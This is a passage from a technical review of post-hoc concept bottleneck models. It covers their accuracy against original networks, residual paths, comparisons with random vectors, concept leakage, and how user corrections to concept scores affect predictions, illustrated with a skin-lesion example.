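| Data | Concepts | Original model | PCBM | PCBM-h |
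|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 170 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | 170 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff | Broden concepts | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| Birds (CUB) | 112 | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 | 8 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC | 8 | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

PCBM scored only 1.6 to 2.9 points below the original model on COCO-Stuff, the bird dataset and HAM10000, but 11 points below it on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ISIC. Yuksekgonul and colleagues are generous in describing PCBM as comparable to the original everywhere except on CIFAR-100, where a larger concept bank later narrowed the gap.

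The two lesion results show how much it matters whether the original network was trained on the same set of images. On HAM10000, Yuksekgonul and colleagues converted a network already trained on those images, and eight concepts were enough to preserve nearly all of its ability to rank lesions. For ISIC, they applied the same backbone and concepts to images from another source, training the last layer on 2,000 images and testing on 500. A hospital that converts an existing network for its own patients is closer to the ISIC case.

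On the birds, the CBM reached 0.629 with the same frozen backbone and far more labels. It also had the same 112 concepts and a linear last layer, but joint training can adjust the concept directions to separate the species better, while PCBM keeps the directions fixed once the probes have found them.

The frozen backbones of 2022 were weak by current standards, and stronger ones might eliminate the accuracy loss. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) repeats the comparison on eight datasets, using a linear probe trained directly on the task as the concept-free baseline. The PCBM it tests uses concept vectors fitted to labelled examples.

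| Data | Linear probe, no concepts | PCBM | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower102 | 99.39 | 98.94 | 0.45 |
| Food101 | 93.05 | 92.20 | 0.85 |
| PACO-LVIS | 85.47 | 83.65 | 1.82 |
| Birds (CUB) | 84.36 | 82.49 | 1.87 |
| Pascal-Part | 95.05 | 93.04 | 2.01 |
| CelebA | 39.07 | 34.02 | 5.05 |
| MonuMAI | 88.16 | 82.04 | 6.12 |
| FunnyBirds | 78.80 | 58.87 | 19.93 |

On the bird photographs, the model without concepts is now 23 points more accurate than the 2022 network, while the loss from conversion has only fallen from 2.4 points to 1.9. Better features evidently raise the accuracy of both models together, but they don't guarantee a small loss. PCBM lost a quarter of its accuracy on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds. Another concept-based method in the comparison, PS-CBM, reached 80.40 there, slightly above the linear probe, so concept models can do well on this task. The problem is either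 PCBM's concept vectors or how well a linear layer can use them.

Midavaine and colleagues reproduced PCBM in 2024 and generally confirmed that conversion preserves performance, but did not confirm the claims about weight editing. They had to fill in missing details and code. Yuksekgonul and colleagues now recommend the study on their code page.

### The residual path

If the concepts miss part of the evidence, the builder can let the model read the frozen features as well. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this hybrid PCBM-h. They first train the concept layer as before and fix it. Then they train a second linear predictor, $r(f(x)) = w_r^{\top} f(x) + b_r$, whose output is added to the logits:

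$$\min_{r}\;\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(w^{\top} s(x_i) + b + r(f(x_i)),\; y_i\big)$$

In the example, if $r(f(x))$ is +0.8, the logit rises from −0.5 to 0.3 and the probability from 0.38 to 0.57, so the prediction becomes "malignant". The veil and streaks contributions are unchanged, and with the concept layer's intercept they still sum to −0.5, which on its own would predict "benign". The prediction changed because of $r(f(x))$, which is not tied to any named concept.

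The order of training matters. Rocchi and colleagues describe a version in which a single last layer receives both the concept scores and the features. This layer can put all its weight on the features and none on the concepts. PCBM-h avoids this by setting the concept weights before training $r$. A user can also delete $r$ at any time to get the plain PCBM back.

The residual path recovered most of the lost performance in the 2022 tests, from 85 percent of it on CIFAR-10 to 94 percent on HAM10000. The figure for ISIC is 76 percent, but it is uncertain because PCBM-h's average of 0.801 has a standard error of 0.056 over ten runs, nearly as large as the improvement.

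This recovery is expected because a linear function of all the features can use every direction that the concept vectors miss, which gives PCBM-h the same freedom as an ordinary linear classifier. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the concepts. On CIFAR-10, replacing the 170 Broden concepts with 206 terms from ConceptNet raised PCBM's accuracy from 0.777 to 0.833, but PCBM-h's only from 0.871 to 0.874.

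The more often the residual path changes PCBM's prediction, the less of the concept explanation remains valid. Yuksekgonul and colleagues examined this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When PCBM was confident, PCBM-h nearly always made the same prediction with similar confidence. The two models disagreed mostly when PCBM had low confidence and was often wrong. The researchers report that every changed prediction corrected a mistake.

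Part of this pattern arises because any modest addition to the logits, whatever it contains, will flip close decisions before clear ones. The stronger evidence is that the flips were corrections, which the training of $r$ explains. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the true label, so images that PCBM misclassifies influence $r$ far more than images it already classifies correctly with 99 percent confidence.

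However, corrections can account for a large share of the model's correct predictions. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 52 to 68 percent, so for at least 16 of every 68 correct predictions, nearly a quarter, the concepts alone gave the wrong class. For those images, a list of concept contributions explains the wrong class rather than the model's final prediction.

The residual path can also change a concept's net effect without changing its reported weight. In the two-feature example, the veil's part of the logit is $0.8\,s_{\text{veil}} = 0.4 f_1 + 0.4 f_2$. If training produced $r(f(x)) = -0.4 f_1 - 0.4 f_2$, the two would cancel and the veil would have no net effect on any prediction, but its weight in the explanation would still be 0.8. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that net effects may differ from the weights and that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.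 They penalise large residual weights and leave a stricter limit to future work.

The residual path can matter a lot for skin lesions, which the analysis of disagreements did not include. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) tested a ResNet-50 backbone with and without the residual path on two lesion image datasets, derm7pt and PH2. Adding the path raised the AUROC from 0.730 to 0.833 on derm7pt and from 0.783 to 0.923 on PH2. Since chance is 0.5, the residual path accounted for about a third of the hybrid's advantage over guessing. On HAM10000 in 2022, it had added only 0.015.

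Someone choosing between the plain PCBM and the hybrid should check the accuracy with and without $r$, and the share of predictions that $r$ changes. If the two accuracies are close, the plain PCBM is the better choice. If they are far apart, the list of concepts needs improving, and the hybrid's explanations are partial until that is done.

### Tests on sound recordings

The original experiments all used images. Midavaine and colleagues applied the method to audio with AudioCLIP, a version of CLIP that also maps sounds into the shared space. They used UrbanSound8K, which has ten classes of city noise, and ESC-50, which has 50 classes of everyday sounds. For the models with text-based concepts, they took the concept names from the datasets' class lists and a general catalogue of sounds.

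| Model | UrbanSound8K | ESC-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.613 | 0.670 |
| PCBM, concepts from text | 0.558 | 0.280 |
| PCBM-h, concepts from text | 0.603 | 0.280 |
| PCBM, concepts from labelled examples | 0.411 | 0.400 |
| PCBM-h, concepts from labelled examples | 0.462 | 0.410 |

Midavaine and colleagues count these results in favour of the main claim, though they write more cautiously in their abstract that PCBMs "may work" for audio. Only the text-based concepts on UrbanSound8K really support the claim. With those concepts, the plain conversion lost 5.5 points and the residual path recovered most of the loss. On ESC-50, the converted models lost 26 to 39 points.

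The residual path's failure on ESC-50 is odd, because a linear predictor with access to all the features should come close to the original model whatever the concepts are. Yet adding the residual path to the text-based model did not change its results. This suggests that there was a problem in training the residual, or that the original classifier does something a linear layer cannot, so the ESC-50 figures are poor evidence about sound concepts themselves.

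### Language models and medical scans

Researchers working on language models have used the idea more often than the exact procedure. Stammer and colleagues include two text datasets in their tests and come close to the accuracy of an ordinary classifier on the same frozen features, but they discover their concepts instead of fitting probes to labelled ones. *Concept Layers* (2025) inserts a concept layer inside a language model and keeps the model's later layers after it. A classifier trained on the original model's output still worked on the altered model's output, though slightly less accurately. This suits systems that already have other software attached, but the method doesn't retrain a last layer, so it gives no concept weights to read.

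*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) applies a method closer to PCBM to a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers by how well people would like them. A language model compares pairs of answers on ten concepts, and a small network learns to predict those ratings. A second small network sets the weights for combining the predicted ratings, so the weights can vary from one input to the next, unlike PCBM's. The preference labels in this experiment are a linear combination of the same ten concepts, so the concept set is complete by construction. Good predictions therefore don't show that ten concepts capture what people actually prefer.

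The best-documented recent conversion is for lung cancer. *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (Tushar, Adamo and Rubin, 2026) starts from two frozen networks that other groups had trained on CT scans. CT-FM was trained on whole scans and outputs 512 features for a nodule, a small spot in the lung. FMCIB was trained specifically on nodules and outputs 4,096.

For their concepts, Tushar and colleagues used eight nodule properties that radiologists already rate, such as spiculation (spiky edges), lobulation (a contour with bulges) and texture. They fitted one linear probe per concept to the median ratings of 2,610 nodules in a public collection, each rated by up to four radiologists. The last layer predicts malignancy from the eight scores and the nodule's size. It is additive, so a prediction splits into one contribution per input. They trained it on 5,302 nodules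 from a second collection and tested it on another 581 from that collection and 2,487 from a different hospital. Many real conversions would also take their concept labels, training diagnoses and external test data from three separate sources.

| Inputs to the malignancy classifier | AUROC, same collection | AUROC, other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule size alone | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Concepts from CT-FM, and size | 0.86 | 0.72 |
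| Concepts from FMCIB, and size | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| All CT-FM features, no concepts | below 0.86 | 0.60 |
| All FMCIB features, no concepts | below 0.86 | 0.67 |

Both converted models beat a linear classifier on the full features at the other hospital, by 12 and 6 points. This is weak evidence that concepts make a model more robust, because the converted models received the nodule's size as a separate input, the feature classifiers did not, and size alone does just as well. Tushar and colleagues conclude that size accounted for most of the discrimination, and they note that a classifier using both the features and size has yet to be compared.

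The concepts added so little because the probes predicted the radiologists' ratings poorly. Tushar and colleagues measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the ratings that a probe accounts for, on nodules the probe was not fitted on. FMCIB's probes did best on how conspicuous a nodule is, with an $R^2$ of 0.24, followed by 0.17 for both spiculation and texture. CT-FM's probes reached 0.11 at most, and calcification, roundness and internal structure were near zero for both networks. FMCIB's probes had an $R^2$ of 0.98 on the nodules used for fitting, but this means little when there are more features than nodules.

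They also moved one concept score at a time from its 10th to its 90th percentile and held the other inputs fixed. Lobulation had the largest effect, raising the predicted risk of cancer by an average of 4 percentage points with CT-FM and 7 with FMCIB. Spiculation added 3 points with either network, and roundness, margin and calcification had almost no effect. These numbers describe how the last layer responds to the concept scores. A large change in the lobulation score corresponds only loosely to a change in what a radiologist would see, since the $R^2$ for lobulation is 0.05 with CT-FM and 0.15 with FMCIB.

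## Why good task accuracy does not show that the concepts mean what they say

As the lesion example showed, the probes and the last layer together form a single linear classifier on the frozen features. Let the $K$ concept vectors be the rows of a matrix $V$. Apart from PCBM's scaling, which only changes the length of each row, the class logits are

$$w^{\top} V f(x) + b$$

The matrix $w^{\top}V$ has one row per class, and each row is a weighted sum of the concept vectors, so its rank, the number of independent directions it responds to, is at most $K$. The original last layer has a matrix $A$ of the same shape. If there are as many concept vectors as features and none is a linear combination of the others, $V$ has an inverse, and the weights $w^{\top} = A V^{-1}$ reproduce the original classifier exactly. Any other linear classifier on these features can be reproduced the same way, whatever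 the concepts are called.

The two-feature lesion classifier shows what this does to an explanation. Its veil vector was $(1, 1)$, its streaks vector was $(-1, 1)$, and its combined rule was $-0.2 f_1 + 1.0 f_2 - 0.9$. Now replace the two vectors with arbitrary ones, $(2, -1)$ for "veil" and $(1, 2)$ for "streaks". Weights of −1.4 and 1.8 restore the same rule. For the lesion with features $(3, 1)$, both new scores are 1, and the logit is

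$$-1.4 \cdot 1 + 1.8 \cdot 1 - 0.9 = -0.5$$

as before. Every prediction on every lesion stays the same, and so does the accuracy. But the veil now appears to count against cancer and the streaks in favour of it, the reverse of the original explanation.

PCBM's elastic-net penalty makes such substitutions harder because the new weights have a larger total size (3.2 instead of 2.0), but the penalty depends only on the weights, not on what the concepts mean. A short concept list doesn't guarantee that the concepts match their names either. A two-class classifier needs only one direction in the features, so a single vector along that direction would preserve all of the classifier's accuracy, even if the vector were named "veil".

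### Random vectors in place of concepts

Most conversions have fewer concepts than features, so an exact copy of the original classifier is usually out of reach. Srivastava and colleagues calculated how close $K$ random vectors can come. For a target function $a \cdot f(x) + b$ on $d$ features, the expected squared error of the best approximation is at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1 - \frac{K}{d}\Big)\|a\|^2$$

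for $K$ below $d$, and zero from $K = d$ onwards. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the features in the direction where they vary most. The vectors span a random $K$-dimensional subspace, which on average contains a fraction $K/d$ of the squared length of $a$. The rest is lost. With 512 random vectors and 2,048 features, the bound falls by only a quarter, but it assumes that the features vary as much in the lost directions as in the most variable one. Real features vary very little in many directions, and losing those costs almost nothing.

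The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma gives another reason to expect random vectors to work. The squared gap between two images' features along one random direction, suitably scaled, is a poor estimate of the squared distance between them, but the average over many random directions is a good one. With 200 directions, the typical error is about 10 percent, whether there are two thousand features or two million. The number of directions needed to keep all the distances among $n$ images roughly right grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Images that were far apart in the features therefore stay far apart in the random scores.

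Schmalwasser and colleagues extend this from a finite set of images to all the images a network might process. They assume the manifold hypothesis, that features lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The number of random directions needed then grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface, $m$, but only logarithmically with $d$. A strongly curved surface needs more directions, and recovering features from it may require a non-linear last layer.

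For a flat surface through the origin, they show how to recover the features exactly. Suppose that $f(x) = Uz$, where the columns of $U$ are $m$ perpendicular vectors of length 1 and $z$ holds $m$ numbers that vary from image to image. Let the rows of $P$ be $K$ random vectors. The recovery takes three steps:

1. The random scores are $s = P f(x) = (PU)z$, which gives $K$ equations for the $m$ unknowns in $z$.
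2. If $K \ge m$, the columns of $PU$ are independent with probability 1, so the equations have a unique solution, $z = (PU)^{+} s$, where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse.
3. The features are $f(x) = U (PU)^{+} s$, and applying the original last layer to them gives the original prediction.

If all 2,048 features were linear mixtures of 60 underlying quantities, 60 random scores would be enough to recover those quantities. Each step is linear, so a single linear last layer can do the whole recovery.

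The construction assumes that the features lie exactly in the subspace, that the original classifier is linear up to its final softmax, and that the random vectors have normally distributed entries. Schmalwasser and colleagues also allow a reversible function such as tanh on the scores, but the new last layer then has to undo it, which a linear layer cannot do. Real features are at best close to such a subspace, and when $K$ barely exceeds $m$, the pseudoinverse can greatly magnify small deviations from it. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, so experiments are needed to test whether ordinary training finds any that are as good.

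Schmalwasser and colleagues tested random vectors in place of concept vectors on CIFAR-100, using a CLIP ResNet-50 backbone. They froze random vectors of length 1 and trained only a linear last layer with an elastic-net penalty. As the number of vectors rose, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. PCBMs, label-free CBMs and VLG-CBMs with concepts from Broden, ConceptNet and GPT-3.5 did only marginally better than the same number of random vectors. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, the bird photographs and the artificial Elements images. A separate linear decoder also reconstructed the original features more accurately as the number of random vectors rose, as the theory predicts.

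Schmalwasser and colleagues credit Midavaine and colleagues with the earlier finding, in 2024, that random vectors perform well in PCBM. These results do not prove that the learned concepts are meaningless. A model with perfect veil and streak detectors might be as accurate as one with random vectors, and accuracy alone would not distinguish them.

### How a score carries more than its concept

A score can detect its concept perfectly and still contain other information about the label. Suppose that half of all lesions with a veil are malignant, and that the veil probe gives the malignant ones a score of 0.95 and the benign ones 0.70. Both scores are above a cut-off of 0.5, so the probe correctly detects the veil every time. But a last layer with a weight of 20 and an intercept of −16.5 turns the two scores into logits of 2.5 and −2.5, or malignancy probabilities of 92 and 8 percent. The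 explanation attributes the diagnosis to the veil, although all of these lesions have one.

This is leakage. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define it as the information that the scores $s$ provide about the label $y$ when the true concepts $c$ are already known:

$$I(y;\, s \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid s, c)$$

The entropy $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the label. In the example, knowing that there is a veil leaves one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. The score removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

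Post-hoc conversion makes leakage likely. If the original network learned to diagnose lesions, its features separate benign from malignant ones. A probe's score is a sum of these features, and nothing in the probe's training requires the score to be equal for all lesions with a veil. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) distinguish this leakage about the task from leakage between concepts. For instance, a veil score might reveal more about streaks than the true presence of a veil does.

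Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested how much information a single concept score can carry. They trained CBMs on the knee x-rays with only one of the ten concepts at a time. With joint training, the error in the predicted grade was between 0.44 and 0.50, whichever concept they chose, compared with 0.42 for all ten. A predictor given the true value of the single concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, so the jointly trained score must have contained a lot of information besides its concept.

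Post-hoc conversion is closer to sequential training. In sequential training, the errors using a single concept's predicted scores were much closer to the errors using its true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues call the two sets of errors similar. But the predicted scores did slightly better than the true values for nine of the ten concepts and equally well for the tenth. Imperfect predictions should normally do worse than the true values, so some leakage probably remained.

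*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) gives even clearer evidence, using artificial images from the Shapes3D dataset. The task was to identify an object's shape, and the concepts were other properties, such as its colour and size. A CBM got every concept and every shape right. Models that passed on only yes-or-no concept values got the shape right 30 percent of the time, because shape is hard to predict from colour and size. The CBM was therefore perfectly accurate on both the concepts and the task even though the concepts could not support its predictions.

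### Leakage and unfaithful probes

The veil probe with scores of 0.95 and 0.70 leaks, but it detects veils without error. A probe can also fail in the opposite way, by responding to lamp glare instead of veils. If glare is equally common in benign and malignant lesions with the same true concepts, the score adds no information about the diagnosis, so it doesn't leak. But anyone who reads it as a veil score will be misled.

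Schmalwasser and colleagues observed this separation on the Elements images. Probes fitted on the task's own images made no concept errors, but the retrained last layer still had a leakage value of 0.56. The measure comes from *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025). Schoen and colleagues say leakage occurs when relevant information does not support a model's decisions, and they measure how much irrelevant concepts contribute. Probes fitted on out-of-domain patterns had a lower value, 0.41, even though they transferred badly to the task, so choosing probes by this measure alone would have led to the wrong ones.

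On the same models, the measure from Makonnen and colleagues was close to zero (0.004 to 0.005). This is expected because an object's colour, texture and shape fully determine its class in Elements, so once the true concepts are known, a score can't reduce uncertainty about the label any further. With a complete concept set, even random vectors have zero leakage by this definition. The measure is therefore informative only when the concepts are incomplete, and a value near zero doesn't show that a score matches its name.

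### Random baselines and sparse layers

The easiest safeguard, which needs no concept labels, is to train a second model with random vectors in place of the concept vectors, keeping the number of vectors, their scaling and the penalty on the last layer the same. Repeating this with several random draws shows how much the result varies by chance. If the named concepts do no better than random vectors, their accuracy is no evidence that they mean what their names say. If they do better, the probes have found directions useful for the task, but the names may still be wrong. For example, a "veil" probe that had learned to detect malignancy directly would easily beat random vectors.

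The comparison is more revealing when each class can use only a few concepts. Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts as the average number of non-zero weights per class. Each cell below gives the accuracy they measured at five effective concepts, followed by the average accuracy over their six settings from five to 30.

| Data and backbone | Random vectors | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
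|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6 / 77.5 | 84.1 / 85.4 | 88.6 / 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5 / 47.2 | 56.5 / 62.2 | 65.7 / 66.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5 / 62.0 | 60.3 / 67.9 | 73.2 / 74.0 |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4 / 40.1 | 31.4 / 52.7 | 60.4 / 66.0 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9 / 73.4 | 53.5 / 69.1 | 75.8 / 75.8 |

With five concepts per class, random vectors usually do much worse, except in the last row, where they beat the label-free CBM by 15 points. The sparse layer could use a different five of the 512 random vectors for each species, and with so many available, some can be useful by chance. VLG-CBM came first throughout, but this doesn't show that its concepts are accurate, because its class-specific labels let the probes partly learn the class itself.

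Sparsity reduces VLG-CBM's accuracy only slightly on most of these datasets, but the limit on weights has to apply during training. When Srivastava and colleagues took a finished label-free CBM for birds and kept only the five largest weights per class, 49 percent of its predictions changed. An explanation that lists only the top five concepts of such a model therefore omits much of what determines the prediction.

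Limiting the whole model to a handful of concepts is much more restrictive than letting each class choose its own. On CIFAR-10, a method that used five concepts in total reached 53.7 percent accuracy, lower than with the random vectors. Neither approach limits the information in each score. A sparse layer leaves fewer scores through which information can leak, but Margeloiu and colleagues' single-concept models show how much can leak through one score.

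### Yes-or-no concepts and stricter training

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.70, and so removes the leakage in the veil example. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) took this approach and attributed part of the problem to insufficient concept sets. It also introduced an autoregressive version, which accounts for relations between concepts when predicting them. Someone converting a network can round the scores too, but needs to keep each probe's intercept, which PCBM discards, to know where the cut-off is.

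Rounding each score to yes or no means the last layer can't distinguish a doubtful veil from an obvious one. It also doesn't stop leakage entirely, as Makonnen and colleagues point out. If a probe's false positives for veils occur mainly on malignant lesions, they carry information about the diagnosis. Many rounded scores together can also carry a lot of information, even if they come from random vectors, because 20 yes-or-no values have over a million combinations.

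Almudévar and colleagues instead change the training. They argue that an ordinary CBM requires each score to contain information about its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information. Their minimal CBM also penalizes the squared difference between each score and a target that depends only on the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. A strong enough penalty gives every lesion with a veil nearly the same score.

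To measure leakage, they withheld some known properties of the images and tested how much the scores revealed about those properties beyond what the concepts revealed. The table gives the average share of uncertainty removed, followed by task accuracy, both in percent.

| Model | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained CBM | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| Autoregressive, yes-or-no concepts | 18.4 / 29.7 | 18.2 / 68.9 | 3.9 / 75.5 |
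| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

The autoregressive model's leakage looks unchanged because Almudévar and colleagues measured it before the rounding. With the strong penalty, the minimal CBM eliminated the measured leakage on Shapes3D, and accuracy fell to about what the concepts can support. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell by three points with almost no reduction in leakage. With the weak penalty on Shapes3D, the measured leakage was only 2.5 percent of the uncertainty about the withheld wall and floor colours, but the model still identified every shape, which it could not have done from the concepts alone. The scores must have contained information about the shape that the measure missed.

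*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) also uses a penalty, which reduces the information that the concept layer holds about the image while preserving its information about the label. Preserving label information can still let leakage through, because the measure doesn't distinguish label information that belongs to the concepts from label information that doesn't. Both methods work best when training can change the features, but a post-hoc conversion freezes the backbone, so a linear probe can only reweight the existing features.

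### Measuring leakage directly

Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage with two additional classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other from the true concepts and the scores together. If the scores contain nothing extra, the second classifier has no advantage. The estimate is the difference between their average losses on $N$ test images:

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \log p(y_i \mid s_i, c_i) - \log p(y_i \mid c_i) \Big]$$

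The probabilities have to be well calibrated, because an overconfident classifier distorts the estimate. Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with 30 controlled levels of leakage, between 500 and 10,000 examples, and 50 or 200 concepts. The estimates generally rose and fell with the true amount of leakage. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gave the most reliable results, ahead of a small neural network and a random forest. Some estimates were negative, although the true amount cannot be, so a small estimate from a small dataset is not very reliable.

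The method needs true concept labels for the task's images. When there are many concepts, a hand-labelled sample large enough to check a probe may be too small to train two classifiers.

### Whether to remove all leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal, because real concept sets are nearly always incomplete and a model that uses only those concepts must lose accuracy. On the bird photographs, CBMs that limit task leakage lost more accuracy than others as the number of concepts fell. The paper calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and it proposes training that encourages benign leakage.

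He adds that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions if its concept set is incomplete. This is true of the correct diagnosis, which may depend on signs missing from the set, but it is less convincing for the model's own output, which the concepts determine completely when there is no leakage or residual path. A doctor can then see that the model relied on veils and streaks, and judge whether those were enough.

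Espinosa Zarlenga also counts residual paths as a form of leakage, since they bring in information from outside the concepts. But the residual path in PCBM-h is a separate term that the builder can measure or switch off, whereas information hidden in the veil score is labelled "veil" in the explanation. A builder who needs the additional accuracy can round the concept scores and leave the rest to the residual path, but then the concepts explain less of the prediction.

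## How probe errors and missing concepts limit corrections by a user

A dermatologist who disagrees with a concept score can replace it for the lesion at hand. The weights of the last layer stay as they are, so changing the score of concept $k$ from $s_k$ to $s'_k$ moves the logit by $w_k(s'_k - s_k)$. If the user corrects a set $S$ of concepts, the changes add up:

$$\Delta = \sum_{k \in S} w_k\,(s'_k - s_k)$$

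The prediction flips only if $\Delta$ has the right sign and is larger in magnitude than the margin, the distance between the logit and zero. With more than two classes, the margin is the gap between the logits of the leading class $a$ and a rival $b$. The correction reduces this gap by $\sum_{k \in S} (w_{bk} - w_{ak})(s'_k - s_k)$, so correcting a concept that has the same weight for both classes does not change the gap.

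### Correcting the example lesion

The lesion with features $(3, 1)$ has a veil score of 2 and a streaks score of −1. With weights of 0.8 and 1.2 and an intercept of −0.9, its logit is −0.5, so the model predicts "benign". Here both probes have their boundary at zero, so the model has detected a veil but no streaks.

The dermatologist sees streaks. Suppose that lesions with streaks have an average streaks score of 1.5, and that this becomes the new value. The logit moves by

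$$1.2 \cdot (1.5 - (-1)) = 3.0$$

to 2.5, and the probability of malignancy rises from 0.38 to 0.92. Any new score above about −0.58 would have been enough to flip the prediction.

Now suppose the dermatologist only wants to confirm the veil and enters a 1 for "present". The score was already 2, so the logit moves by $0.8 \cdot (1 - 2) = -0.8$ to −1.3, and confirming this warning sign lowers the probability of malignancy to 0.21. PCBM's scores have no common scale, so the software has to translate "present" into a suitable score for each concept.

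A residual path can keep even a well-chosen correction from changing the prediction, because its input is the frozen features and the user changes only the concept scores. If the residual adds −3 for this lesion, the logit starts at −3.5. Correcting the streaks score raises it by 3.0 as before, but only to −0.5, and the prediction remains "benign". Koh and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a side channel like this may respond to the concept that the user is correcting. If part of the −3 comes from the same features that made the streaks probe fail, the correction fixes the error in the streaks score but not in the residual.

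### Choosing the replacement value

Koh and colleagues used bird models whose last layer also takes unbounded scores as input. To correct a concept, they set its score to the 95th percentile of that concept's scores over the training images if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. This rule is convenient for a converted model because it needs no concept labels for the task's images.

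Setting a concept's score to the 95th percentile when a user marks it as present works best for concepts that are neither rare nor nearly universal. If only 2 percent of lesions have a veil and the probe ranks them perfectly, marking the veil as present enters the score of a lesion without one. If half of the lesions have a veil, the 95th percentile of all scores is the 90th percentile among those with a veil, so the correction describes a more pronounced veil than most. Averaging the scores of labelled positive examples avoids both problems, but the examples have to resemble the task's own images.

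Koh and colleagues call the rule ad hoc and suspect it weakened their corrections. They also trained a version whose last layer received probabilities between 0 and 1, so a user's answer could go in directly. Corrections helped this version more, but without them it misclassified 22.4 percent of the birds, compared with 19.9 percent for the other version.

A correction can also push a score in the right direction instead of setting it to a fixed value. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a constant to the score of every concept labelled as present. This can't cause the error with the veil, since confirming a concept never lowers its score. Accuracy rose from 81.7 to 87.1 percent on ImageNet and from 76.5 to 83.2 percent on the birds. In a control that shuffled the concept labels but raised the same number of scores per image, accuracy on the birds fell to 53.5 percent, so it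 mattered which concepts were raised. However, the true labels also made 9.9 percent of the previously correct bird predictions wrong, so accurate concept labels can still cause errors on individual images.

### Accurate probes, poor probes and ignored concepts

If a probe already gives the right score, $s'_k - s_k$ is close to zero and the user has little to correct. Laguna and colleagues note that a model whose features track the concepts almost perfectly should gain little from corrections. This limit is harmless, but models with many concepts rarely reach it because small error rates accumulate. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) trained a CBM to check Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, such as whether a given row contains every digit once. When the concept predictions were 97.5 percent accurate, a quarter of the boards had at least one wrong concept. At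 92.3 percent accuracy, 59 percent of the boards did.

Poor probes leave much more to correct, but the last layer was trained on their scores, errors included, and not on the true values a user enters. As the analysis of noisy concepts showed, noise as large as the signal halves a concept's weight. If this reduced the weight on streaks from 1.2 to 0.6, the dermatologist's correction would raise the logit by 1.5 instead of 3.0, even though the correction is fully reliable.

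The weight can even have the wrong sign. If the streaks probe responds mostly to body hair, and most hairy lesions in the training set are benign, the last layer will learn a negative weight for "streaks". This weight helps predictions as long as the probe's score measures hair, but it lowers the malignancy score when a dermatologist marks real streaks as present.

Koh and colleagues saw signs of this mismatch on the knee x-rays. Once all ten concepts were corrected, a label predictor trained on the true concept values made smaller errors than predictors trained on predicted values, though it did slightly worse without corrections. Post-hoc conversion normally trains on predicted values because the true ones aren't available. Laguna and colleagues, however, found little difference under correction between independent, sequential and joint training, on either synthetic data or chest x-rays.

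The architecture of the label predictor may also affect how much corrections help. On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced a three-layer network with a single linear layer and found that corrections helped less, although task and concept accuracy had been similar before any corrections. They could not explain the difference. Post-hoc CBMs usually have a linear last layer, so they may also benefit less from corrections, but the finding comes from one dataset.

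Correcting a concept whose weight is zero cannot change the prediction. The elastic-net penalty is designed to set some weights to zero, and it tends to remove concepts with uninformative scores, which are often the ones that most need correcting. An experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues shows how removing such concepts can limit the gain from corrections. They generated small pictures of two types of robot that differ in body parts such as heads, feet and knees. At 32 by 32 pixels, the concept detector did no better than chance at detecting whether a robot had knees. Their CBM still kept a useful weight for knees because they trained its last layer on the true concept values. Correcting every concept then raised accuracy by about 8 points.

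They next forced the weight on knees to zero. This made the model more accurate before any corrections, since it no longer relied on guesses, but the gain from correcting every concept shrank to 1 or 2 points. A post-hoc conversion would tend to do the same automatically, because guesses don't help the last layer make better predictions during training. Someone who compared the two models only on uncorrected images would choose the one that corrections barely improve.

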